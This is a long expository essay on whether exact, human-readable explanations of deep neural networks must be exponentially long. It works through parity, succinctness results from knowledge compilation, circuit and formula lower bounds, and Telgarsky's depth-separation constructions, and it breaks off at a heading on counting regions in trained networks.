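# Must a faithful, human-readable explanation of a deep network be exponentially long?

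## The question and the argument behind it

A deep neural network is a mathematical function computed in many small steps. Its smallest part, a unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, so a network with three layers computes f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are mostly right on a large set of examples.

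Researchers can read every number inside a deep network exactly, and change any of them at will, and still not know why the network produces its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as a reversal of the usual situation in science. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain those outputs in a way people can understand.

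Some functions that a network computes in a few dozen steps take an astronomically long list of if-then rules to write out. One worry about explaining networks is that every accurate and readable explanation might have to be that long, in which case better tools would not help.

### Formats and lengths

Here, an explanation is a text in some representation language, which is a format for writing down functions where every text has a definite meaning and size. Examples include rule lists, computer programs, and decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

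Researchers measure size in different ways. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, count the bits in the shortest binary encoding of a text, which lets them compare very different formats. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, mostly use the depth of a decision tree, which is the largest number of questions on any path through it. A tree with small depth can still be very long when written out in full. At depth 20, it can have 2²⁰ end points, about a million.

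A format is readable, in a weak sense, if a person can follow each of its steps. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposes a stricter test called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take an input and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. No format passes this test at every size, and Lipton suggests that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Short descriptions aren't always readable either, since a compressed computer file is shorter than the original and usually harder to understand.

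The table shows why it matters whether an explanation is exponentially long. Suppose a network has size n, its explanation has either n³ or 2ⁿ lines, and a reader takes one second per line.

| n | n³ lines | Reading time | 2ⁿ lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 8,000 | 2 hours | about 1 million | 12 days |
| 50 | 125,000 | 35 hours | about 10¹⁵ | 36 million years |
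| 100 | 1 million | 12 days | about 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years |

Polynomial growth, such as n³, can be unpleasant. Exponential growth soon puts reading out of the question.

"Exponential" describes how the length of the shortest explanation, in a given format, grows along a family of larger and larger networks. For any single network, that length is a fixed number. Bergsträßer and colleagues define exponential growth as at least 2^(c·n^d) for networks of size n, where c and d are positive constants that can be small. With c = 1 and d = ½, the lower bound for a network of size 100 is only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lines, fewer than n³. So an engineer can learn little about a particular network from a theorem about exponential growth until someone works out the constants.

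### What an explanation has to match

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, either on all inputs or on some stated distribution of them. Mechanistic faithfulness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness, also requires the explanation's intermediate values to closely match the network's at each layer.

A model can predict another model's outputs fairly well yet compute them very differently. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce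 much of the behaviour of one that doesn't. ProPublica's model may have predicted the scores fairly well, but it was not evidence of how COMPAS computes them.

Matching layer by layer is also difficult because layers may not be the natural units of a computation. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out that several layers can sometimes be merged into one, or one split into several, without changing the function. They instead ask that an explanation let its reader reconstruct each component it covers, to within a chosen tolerance.

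A mechanistically faithful explanation exactly matches every intermediate value and the output, so it is also behaviourally faithful. If behavioural faithfulness already forces explanations in some format to be long, mechanistic faithfulness therefore cannot make them shorter. But a flat list of rules has no intermediate values to match the network's layers, so mechanistic faithfulness requires a format that builds results from earlier ones. Such formats have the best chance of staying short.

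The length of an explanation also depends on whether it covers the whole network or one decision. Lipton notes that the number of nodes in a decision tree may grow much faster than the length of the path that a single input takes. In the tree of depth 20, explaining one decision takes 20 questions and answers. For a neural network, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a "straightforward explanation" of a single output, which records every arithmetic step from input to output. This record always exists and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output, but it is rarely illuminating. Bressan and colleagues observe that explaining the whole network this way would require joining the explanations of single decisions over all possible inputs, of which there may be infinitely many.

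### The argument for blow-up

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Deep networks express some functions compactly, because they compose many small steps.
2. Readable formats cannot express these functions compactly: the smallest text for them is exponentially larger than the network.
3. A faithful explanation must agree with the network exactly, on every input.
4. A network that people care about computes such a function.

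Therefore any faithful, readable explanation of that network is exponentially long.

A small example gives some support to the first two premises. A network can decide whether n bits contain an odd number of ones by going through them one at a time and keeping a running answer. If a is the answer so far and b is the next bit, the new answer is a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1), so the network needs n − 1 steps of a few units each. The same function can be written in disjunctive normal form (DNF), a flat list of rules of the kind "if all these conditions hold, answer yes". A rule that left out even one bit would apply to two inputs that differ only in that bit, and one of those has an even number of ones. Each rule must therefore mention all n bits, so it covers exactly one input. Since 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs have an odd number of ones, the list needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules, which is more than 500 trillion for 50 bits.

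Bergsträßer and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an idealised version of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Each attention head in this version copies information from exactly one position. For some families of these transformers, every equivalent formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for sequences with operators such as "since" and "until", is at least exponentially larger. LTL is a much richer format than a flat rule list, so the exponential size is not due only to choosing a weak format.

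However, the odd-number function can also be explained by a procedure that starts with "even" and switches between "even" and "odd" at each one in the input. This explanation is exact, anyone can follow it, and it does not get longer as n grows. So the second premise is true of DNF but false of readable formats in general, at least for this function. The theorems use a formal definition of succinctness, which compares the size of the smallest text in one specified format with that in another. Proving the conclusion as stated would require a result about every format a person can read, and nobody has a mathematical definition of that class.

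Requiring exact agreement is a choice of standard, and interpretability researchers disagree about it. Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so one can trust neither the explanation nor the model. Gauderis and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, relative to a distribution of inputs. Drawing on the principle of minimum description length, they look for the least complex explanation above a faithfulness threshold that the user sets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that the right precision depends on the purpose. A guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than a rough attempt at steering. Stating an error rate doesn't fully settle the standard, because the average error over typical inputs can be very low while the worst-case error is very high.

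For explanations of single decisions, it is not even clear what the exact standard would be. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them are sufficiency, which checks whether the model's score holds up when only the cited words remain, and comprehensiveness, which checks whether the score falls when they are removed. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word alone would make a model call it positive. An explanation that cites only "superb" does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement of faithfulness is incompletely specified, and that the rest has to come from the setting.

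The theorems do not establish the remaining claim, that a network people care about computes a function of the bad kind. One family of transformers is enough to prove that transformers are exponentially more succinct than LTL, and Bergsträßer and colleagues construct theirs by hand to count up to enormous numbers. Whether training ever produces anything similar is an empirical question.

### The list of weights

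A list of a network's weights and how its units connect is already an exact description of the network. It matches the network on every input and at every intermediate step, and it is no longer than the network because it is the network written down. The argument can therefore show exponential blow-up only for particular formats of explanation, not for explanation in general.

Rao (2025) gives a formal counterpart in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao measures an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that explaining a model to within any given error never requires more complexity than the model itself has. The proof takes only a line or two, because the model can serve as its own explanation with zero error.

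Rudin draws a pessimistic conclusion from much the same fact. If an explanation were completely faithful, Rudin writes, "the explanation would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original. A completely faithful explanation does have to compute the same function as the model, but it can be a far shorter and clearer text, as the rule for odd and even shows.

Still, the weights are a poor explanation. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, grants that a network's full sequence of matrices formally specifies a computation, but denies that it is informative in the way an algorithm should be. Seiller uses "succinct algorithm" to mean only a description whose size, as a fraction of the program's, tends to zero as programs grow, and calls having one a strong form of explainability. A counting argument then shows that the proportion of programs with such a description also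 tends to zero, because there are too few short descriptions to cover them all.

This counting argument does not support exponential blow-up. The shortest description of an incompressible program is about as long as the program itself, so description length grows only linearly with program size. The argument also covers all programs of a given size, whereas training selects networks that do well on structured data, so trained networks may well be among the compressible exceptions.

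The observation about the weights applies only to descriptions of what the network computes, but people often want to know why some regularity in its behaviour holds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment organisation, gives an example in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, needs perhaps 200 bits to describe, but a correlation between cells might be explainable only by one particular pattern of 250 cells. Explanations of this sort can be longer than the description of the system, with no upper limit.

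### Four questions

Much of the confusion about this topic comes from treating four questions as one: whether a short explanation exists, whether a person can read it, whether anyone can find it with reasonable effort, and whether anyone can check claims about it.

Theorems on succinctness concern only the size of the smallest adequate text that exists, no matter who or what produces it. Bressan and colleagues say this explicitly and do not consider how hard it is to obtain the decision trees whose existence they study.

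An explanation can be far too long for a person to read even if its length doesn't grow exponentially. ARC uses the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Reading one parameter per second would take about 5,500 years, so an explanation as long as the network is useless to a human reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters, but it would have to grow much more slowly to be readable. Dividing 175 billion by its base-2 logarithm still leaves about 150 years of reading, while its square root would take about five days. Even a short explanation might rely on what they call alien concepts, which matter to the network's computation but which no human could grasp. They conjecture that there are few or no such concepts, but offer no argument that this is true.

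Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that finding an explanation may take a lot of computation even when a good one exists. ARC does not require that a human can read the explanation. One with 175 billion parameters would be far too large for a person, but a computer might be able to search for it while training the model. In the Game of Life, ARC argues, a search that uses as much computation as the simulation would find the relevant patterns about as quickly as they emerge by chance. ARC considers it plausible but unproved that, in general, finding explanations takes no more computation than finding and running the model.

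Someone with an exact and compact description of a network, such as its complete list of weights, may still be unable to determine whether it accepts any input. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete for their transformers, as is deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm for the first problem needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

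## How the same function can be short in one language and exponentially long in another

A theorem about succinctness settles whether short texts exist, and it does so for one pair of formats at a time. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, use the following definition. A language L₁ is at least as succinct as a language L₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every text α in L₂ has an equivalent text β in L₁ with

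|β| ≤ p(|α|).

The bars denote size, and two texts are equivalent if they give the same answer on every input. L₁ is strictly more succinct than L₂ if the condition holds as stated but fails when L₁ and L₂ are swapped. If it fails both ways, the two languages are incomparable.

Proving the relation requires a translation that works for every text in L₂, with one polynomial bounding the growth in size. Refuting it is easier, because one family of functions is enough if their smallest texts grow polynomially in L₂ but faster than any polynomial in L₁. A single function is not enough, because any two fixed sizes satisfy some polynomial bound. The refutation does not show how functions outside the family behave.

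In *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Čepek and Glišić (2024) compare binary decision diagrams with a format that resembles explanation by example. A text in this format is a list of example inputs, or prototypes, each labeled yes or no, and a new input gets the label of the prototype from which it differs in the fewest positions. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions that works like a decision tree, except that separate branches can rejoin. To translate a list of k prototypes into a diagram, they build a small diagram of about n² questions that finds which of two prototypes is closer to an n-bit input, then link about k²/2 copies of it to find the closest of all k. The list takes up kn bits, so the full diagram is never much larger than the square of the list's size. Decision diagrams are therefore at least as succinct as prototype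 lists. The converse fails because one family of functions needs 2ⁿ prototypes but only a diagram of size proportional to n.

### Parity, counted exactly

That family is parity, the standard name for the odd-number function: is the number of ones among n bits odd?

Every DNF rule for parity must mention all n bits, since flipping an omitted bit would change the correct answer while the rule still applied. The list therefore needs a separate rule for each input with an odd number of ones. Inputs come in pairs that differ only in the first bit, and one member of each pair has an odd number of ones, so the list needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules. For three bits, the four rules are "only the first", "only the second", "only the third" and "all three". For 20 bits, there are 524,288 rules of 20 conditions each, or about 10.5 million conditions.

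Parity also has no short decision tree, because flipping any bit changes the answer. If a path skipped a bit, two inputs of different parity would get the same answer, so every path must test all n bits and the tree has 2ⁿ end points. A prototype list must also contain all 2ⁿ inputs, because each input's n nearest neighbours all have the opposite answer, and Čepek and Glišić show that an input isolated in this way must itself be on the list.

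Parity can be computed with n − 1 XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first gate takes the first two bits, and each later gate takes the previous result and the next bit. One could object that XOR is just parity on two bits, so this format has the answer built in. An ordered decision diagram, in which the questions come in the same order along every path, has no such gate. For parity it needs one question about the first bit and two about each later bit, one for readers who have seen an odd number of 1s so far and one for those who have seen an even number. That makes 2n − 1 questions and two end points. The decision tree contains the same questions, but its paths never rejoin, so it needs a separate copy for every possible history of answers.

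An ordinary logical formula, built from "and", "or" and "not" with no reuse of results, falls in between. Split the bits into two halves, and let p and q be the parities of the halves. The total is odd exactly when

(p and not q) or (not p and q).

Each half appears twice, once plain and once negated, and the negated version can be just as short. Doubling the number of bits therefore quadruples the length, which gives n² mentions of inputs when n is a power of 2, and 448 when n is 20. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that n² is also the minimum.

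The table collects the sizes.

| Format | Unit of size | n bits | 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | end points | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |
| Prototype list | prototypes | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |
| DNF | rules | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 524,288 |
| Formula with "and", "or", "not" | mentions of inputs | about n² | 448 |
| Ordered decision diagram | questions | 2n − 1 | 39 |
| Chain of XOR gates | gates | n − 1 | 19 |

The formula uses the same three logical connectives as the long DNF list, but it is short because it can put one condition inside another. Length also depends on which basic conditions are allowed. If a rule may require that exactly k of the bits are ones, then a flat list of ten rules is enough for 20 bits: exactly one, exactly three, and so on up to 19.

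### What a limit on nesting costs

A DNF has two levels, an "or" of several "ands". How many levels does parity need before it becomes cheap? Johan Håstad, a complexity theorist, answered this in the 1980s for circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates, where a gate can take any number of inputs and later gates can reuse its result. With d levels (leaving out the "nots"), parity on n bits needs at least

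2^(c·n^(1/(d−1)))

gates, where c is a positive constant that depends only on d. For two levels the exponent is proportional to n, as with the DNF. For three it is proportional to the square root of n, and for four to the cube root.

This is close to the best possible. For the parity of 100 bits, a flat list would need 2⁹⁹ rules, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Splitting the bits into ten blocks of ten gives a much smaller circuit. A DNF over the ten block parities has 512 rules. Each block parity, like its negation, can be written as an "and" of 512 clauses of the form "at least one of these is true". These "ands" merge with the "ands" in the DNF's rules, so the whole circuit has three levels. It has 10,753 gates and about 2.7 million wires, which a computer could store easily but a person would find tedious to read.

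Length still grows exponentially for any fixed number of levels. A format avoids this if its nesting can deepen slowly as n grows, as in the n² formula, where each doubling of n adds two levels.

*Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths* (2026) contains a new proof of essentially the same bound, using a method that had previously worked only for depths 3 and 4. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the first version by itself, with the much weaker exponent n^(3^(−d)). The human author raised this to roughly n^(1/(2d−2)) and identified a combinatorial conjecture that would close the remaining gap. The model then proved the conjecture with some high-level direction.

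Håstad's theorem does not carry over to neural networks, because a ReLU unit can add and these gates cannot. One hidden layer of about n units is enough to add up the bits and determine whether the total is odd or even. Parity therefore separates even shallow networks from flat rule lists, so it gives no evidence that depth in particular makes networks hard to explain.

### The knowledge compilation map

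Darwiche and Marquis make a broader comparison than the parity example, covering more than a dozen formats and all functions of yes-or-no inputs. They work in knowledge compilation, which means converting a body of logical knowledge into a form that a computer can query quickly, even if the conversion itself is slow.

A circuit of "and" and "or" gates in which "not" applies only to inputs is in negation normal form, or NNF. Its size is the number of wires. Adding restrictions to NNF one by one produces narrower languages. The table shows which questions each restriction makes it possible to answer fast, meaning in polynomial time.

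| Language | Added restriction | Questions that gain a fast answer |
|---|---|---|
| NNF | none | none |
| DNNF | the parts of an "and" share no inputs | Does any input get a yes? Which ones? |
| d-DNNF | the alternatives of an "or" exclude each other | Does every input get a yes? How many do? |
| FBDD | every "or" is a question about a single input | none known |
| OBDD | the questions come in a fixed order | Do two texts compute the same function? |

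FBDD and OBDD are free and ordered binary decision diagrams. Each language in the table is strictly more succinct than the one below it, although some of these results assume that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, a standard conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP. Faster answers therefore require longer texts, but a longer text does not always give faster answers. Moving from d-DNNF to FBDD can lengthen a text enormously without making any of these questions easier, as far as anyone knows. DNF is strictly less succinct than DNNF, yet supports no additional queries. Darwiche and Marquis advise choosing the queries first, and then the most succinct language that supports them.

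The formats are only partially ordered by compactness, so we can't rank them all and pick the top one. For example, DNF and ordered decision diagrams are incomparable, because parity has a small diagram and a huge DNF, while other functions have a small DNF and a huge diagram.

This order doesn't measure readability either. Darwiche and Marquis separate languages that people can read and write fairly easily, such as lists of clauses, from languages that suit fast queries. They don't formally define the first group, and they say that the most powerful languages in the second aren't suitable for people to interpret directly. DNNF may well be an excellent format for a verification tool even if people find it hard to read.

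Bova, Capelli and colleagues later proved one of the conditional results unconditionally in *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014). They took sparse but well-connected graphs, assigned one input to each of the n points, and required every link to have at least one end switched on. Written as a flat list of clauses, this function needs one short clause per link, and the number of links is proportional to n. Every DNNF for the same function has size at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. The nested DNNF is exponentially long because the parts of an "and" in it may not share inputs, whereas the clauses in the flat list often do.

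A second separation involves a function that takes one sentence to state: count the ones among n bits, call the total i, and output bit i. On the input 0110 the total is 2 and the second bit is 1, so the output is 1. Bryant had proved that ordered decision diagrams for this function are exponentially large. Intuitively, this is probably because a reader who takes the bits in a fixed order learns only at the end which one mattered, and has to remember a lot until then. Bova (2016), in *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, showed that sentential decision diagrams (SDDs) need only a size proportional to n³. A branch in an SDD can depend on a condition over several inputs, so the diagram can be divided into cases of the form "there are exactly i ones, and bit i is one", each with its own small ordered diagram. SDDs also keep the main fast queries of ordered diagrams, so here changing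 the format avoids exponential size while giving up very little.

### Most functions are long in every language

Each separation so far concerns a function that has a short description in at least one language, but most functions have no short description in any of these languages. This follows from a counting argument that Claude Shannon applied to circuits in 1949.

There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, and a function can output yes or no on each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. Any language has fewer than 2^L texts shorter than L bits, and each text describes at most one function. If L = 2ⁿ − 10, fewer than one function in 1,024 has a text shorter than L bits. When n = 20, nearly every function therefore needs at least 1,048,566 bits in any language, which is about as long as a complete table of its outputs. For circuits, the same argument shows that nearly every function needs around 2ⁿ/n gates,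 since describing a gate means naming the two earlier gates that feed it, and each name takes several bits.

Although a network could in principle compute any function, one that has been built and stored is itself a short description of the function it computes. A fixed arrangement of units with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and a million 16-bit weights can compute at most 2^(16,000,000) of the 2^(2^1000) possible functions, where 2^1000 is a number with 302 digits. These functions all belong to the tiny compressible minority, so the incompressibility of nearly all other functions is no evidence about them. Similarly, Seiller's count of programs is no evidence about the ones that training selects.

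Counting can't prove an exponential gap even when restricted to functions with small circuits. Circuits with s gates compute at most about 2^(c·s·log s) functions, for a constant c, and there are enough formulas of length not much greater than s to give each function its own. So counting can't rule out that every small circuit has an equivalent formula nearly as small. Proving such a gap requires an argument about a particular function and a particular format, such as the one that flips an input bit that a rule omits.

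### Formulas against circuits

For many pairs of formats, nobody has found such an argument. The most important pair is formulas and circuits, which differ only in whether a writer may name an intermediate result and reuse it.

If we write out a chain of XOR gates as a formula, its length roughly doubles with each added bit, because each step uses the previous result twice, once plain and once negated. For 20 bits, the formula contains about 1.6 million mentions of inputs. Repeatedly splitting the bits in half gives an equivalent formula with only 448. Getting a very long formula by unfolding a circuit therefore doesn't prove that no short one exists.

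A rearrangement like this may not always exist. The complexity theorists Rossman and Srinivasan say it is wide open whether every function with polynomial-size circuits also has polynomial-size formulas. Most researchers expect that the answer is no. Karchmer and Wigderson proved this for circuits and formulas without "not", using the problem of whether a path connects two points in a graph. Nobody has proved it for circuits and formulas that allow "not".

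Known lower bounds on the size of general formulas for explicit functions are far from exponential. *Break the cubic barrier for de Morgan formulas*, an entry in an online list of open problems, traces the record from n^1.5 in 1961 to n² in 1971, then to n^2.5, and then to just under n³ in a 1998 paper by Håstad, whose bound Tal sharpened in 2014. The method behind the cubic bound fixes most of the inputs at random and measures how much the formula shrinks. It cannot prove a bound beyond n³, and as of August 2026 no other method had done so.

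The main plan for getting further relies on a conjecture by Karchmer, Raz and Wigderson about composed functions, which apply a function g to each of several blocks of bits and then apply f to the results. They conjecture that the formula depth this requires is roughly the depth for f plus the depth for g, so computing g and then f would be nearly optimal. A function has polynomial-size formulas exactly when it has formulas of depth proportional to log n. If the conjecture holds, composing a small hard function with itself enough times would produce a function that needs more depth than that but still has polynomial-size circuits, so its formulas would have to be superpolynomially large.

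In November 2026, Chukhin, Kulikov and colleagues proved a related result in *Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One*. Being free to choose which of polynomially many instances of a problem to solve reduces the required formula depth by at most a logarithmic amount. The conjecture itself remains open.

Several much more famous problems in complexity theory were solved in the same month, but none appears to settle this one. Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It shows that the permanent, a polynomial in the n² entries of a matrix, needs circuits of more than polynomial size when the gates can only add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the theorem does not imply the corresponding separation for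 circuits with "and", "or" and "not" gates. The theorem also gives a lower bound on circuit size, whereas this question needs a function with small circuits but large formulas.

A result from OpenAI comes closer to ordinary circuits. Its proof about the speed of matrix multiplication contains a lower bound for deciding whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bound is n times a power of log n, the first of its kind to grow faster than n. OpenAI proved it for a type of algebraic network, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) supplies a computer-checked translation to Boolean circuits. The bound is still far below superpolynomial.

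This could change quickly. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) reviewed that week's proofs and wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Even such a proof would not automatically separate formulas from polynomial-size circuits, since P and NP are a different pair of classes.

A yes-or-no network with a fixed number of layers and weights of modest precision is known to have an equivalent formula of polynomial size. A circuit can add m numbers in a depth that grows only with log m, so such a network, with size n and L layers, unfolds into a formula of size at most about n^(cL) for some constant c. But even if c were only 1, a network of size 1,000 with ten layers would get a bound of 10³⁰, which is no more helpful to a reader than an exponential one. If the number of layers grows with the network, the bound is no longer polynomial.

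## How depth multiplies the number of cases

Nobody has proved that small circuits can require exponentially long formulas, but a similar gap between deep and shallow neural networks has a one-page proof. The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either off (it outputs zero) or on. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The input space therefore splits into linear regions, each with its own linear formula.

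A list of all the regions and their formulas describes the network exactly, and is perhaps the most obvious description to try. Each entry has the form "if the input lies here, compute this", but the number of entries is a problem.

### Folding an interval twenty times

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, built the proof around a function called the tent map. For inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units compute it:

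T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

Up to x = ½ the second unit is off, so T(x) = 2x. After that, T(x) = 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, in two linear pieces. The output lies between 0 and 1, so it is a valid input for another copy of the same module, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

Applying T to its own output gives T(T(x)), which has four pieces. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) makes one complete rise and fall. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) makes a second. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so k applications give 2^k pieces, with slopes of 2^k and −2^k. Each application adds only two units to the network. With k = 20, the network has 40 units and 1,048,576 pieces.

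A network with a single hidden layer, where every unit reads the input directly, needs far more units to do this. Each unit switches modes at most at one point, so n units cut the line into at most n + 1 pieces. Twenty applications of T produce 2²⁰ pieces, so matching them takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 units. Telgarsky's general rule is that adding two functions, as a network does with units in the same layer, at most adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them, as it does with successive layers, can multiply those numbers.

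*Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that a ReLU network with layers of n₁, …, n_L units has at most (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1) pieces along any straight line. This bound gives a minimum network size at each depth for a function with a given number of pieces. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a layer of p units that folds an interval p times. Stacking such layers comes close to the minimum. For the function with 2²⁰ pieces, the sizes are as follows.

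| Hidden layers | Minimum number of units | Units in the folding construction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 2,046 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 124 | 128 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 |

Most of the reduction in size comes from the second layer. Still, for any fixed number of layers, the size grows exponentially with k, much as it does for circuits of fixed depth.

A shallow network can't get close to this function either. Twenty applications of T label 2²⁰ evenly spaced points alternately 0 and 1. Telgarsky proves that a function with t pieces mislabels at least a fraction (n − 4t)/(3n) of n such points. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units therefore mislabels at least 33% of the 2²⁰ points, while random guessing would mislabel about half. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extends the result to average error over a continuous range of inputs.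 For every k, a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can match to within an average error of 1/64.

All of this happens even with a single input. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the advantage of depth comes from composition, not from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

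The function with a million pieces can still be explained in one line, as T applied twenty times. Starting from 0.3, the values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, alternating between 0.4 and 0.8 and ending at 0.8. This explanation is exact and matches the network at every layer, so it is both behaviourally and mechanistically faithful. A quicker formula, from Telgarsky's proof, multiplies x by 2¹⁹, drops the whole-number part, and applies T once. For 0.3 that gives 157,286.4, then 0.4, then 0.8. The formula gives the right output for every input but skips the network's intermediate values, so it is only behaviourally faithful.

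### How many regions are possible

With more than one input, the pieces become regions of a plane or a higher-dimensional space. Montúfar and colleagues observe that every region corresponds to a pattern of on and off units, so a network with N units has at most 2^N regions. With few inputs, most of these patterns never occur.

They explain the growth with depth by comparing a layer to folding paper. The function that takes (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|) folds the plane twice, so that its four quadrants lie on top of each other. Any line that a later layer draws on the folded sheet appears in all four quadrants once the sheet is unfolded. For d inputs and L layers of n ≥ d units each, they prove that some choice of weights gives at least

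⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) · [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)]

regions, where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. The first factor counts the copies that the earlier layers make by folding, and the second counts the regions that the last layer draws in each copy.

For a network with two inputs and five layers of ten units, the formula gives 25⁴ × 56, or about 22 million regions. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) derives an upper bound that comes to 56⁵, or about 551 million, for this network. With all 50 units in one layer, the maximum is only 1,276.

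These are maxima over all choices of weights, and the same architecture can produce very few regions. Halving the weights on the two units of the tent map lowers its peak from 1 to ½. Its output then never exceeds ½, and applying the map again leaves that output unchanged. Composing twenty copies still takes 40 units but produces only two pieces. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) examines which functions become hard to represent when a network composes them with themselves, and notes that slight changes to the weights can greatly alter the behaviour. Montúfar and colleagues point out that a network with many regions keeps them if the changes to its weights are small enough. So a random choice of weights has some chance, though possibly a tiny one, of producing a huge number of regions.

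### Unrolling a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is another way to write out the cases. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, convert a ReLU network into an exactly equivalent tree with one level per unit. Each level tests whether its unit is on. Earlier tests have fixed the modes of the previous layers, so the unit's total is a linear function of the network's input, and the test is whether that function is above zero. Each path ends at a leaf with one linear formula.

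The full tree has 2^N leaves, one for each on/off pattern of the N units. Five hidden units give 32 leaves, and the 40 units of the repeated tent map give more than a trillion. Most of those leaves are unreachable. For x above 0, for example, the first unit in each pair is off only when its own input is exactly 0, so the tree doesn't need to test it. Without the unnecessary tests, the tree has 2^20 leaves and 20 tests on each path, and works as a binary search for the piece that contains x.

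The very long formula for parity had a short equivalent, but no short tree can compute the tent map. Each leaf of a tree with one input covers a single interval, so a tree with linear formulas at its leaves needs at least as many leaves as the function has pieces. Adding up the outputs of many trees, as boosting methods do, doesn't avoid the problem. To approximate the function from Telgarsky's 2016 theorem to within the same error of 1/64, such a sum needs more than 2^(k³) nodes in total.

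Monke and colleagues avoid building the full tree by building only the branches that at least one training example reaches. Each level then has at most as many nodes as there are examples, so the size of the tree is at most the number of examples times the number of units. They compared their algorithm with an earlier one by Nguyen and colleagues on three small classification datasets, including Iris flowers. The earlier algorithm's running time grew roughly as the 19th power of the number of hidden units, while the new algorithm's grew as a power between 1.3 and 1.5. Extrapolating to 10,000 hidden units, they estimate that the new algorithm would take 3 to 30 minutes and the earlier one more than 10⁴⁹ years.

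The smaller tree is less faithful because it is exact only for the training examples and other inputs whose patterns occur among them. An input with a new pattern has no branch to follow until someone adds one. The tree is also still too long to read. For 10,000 units, it would take an estimated 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, and a single question in it can involve every input feature. Monke and colleagues accept that people may find such trees too complex, and they use them mainly to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output.

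### Counting regions in trained networks

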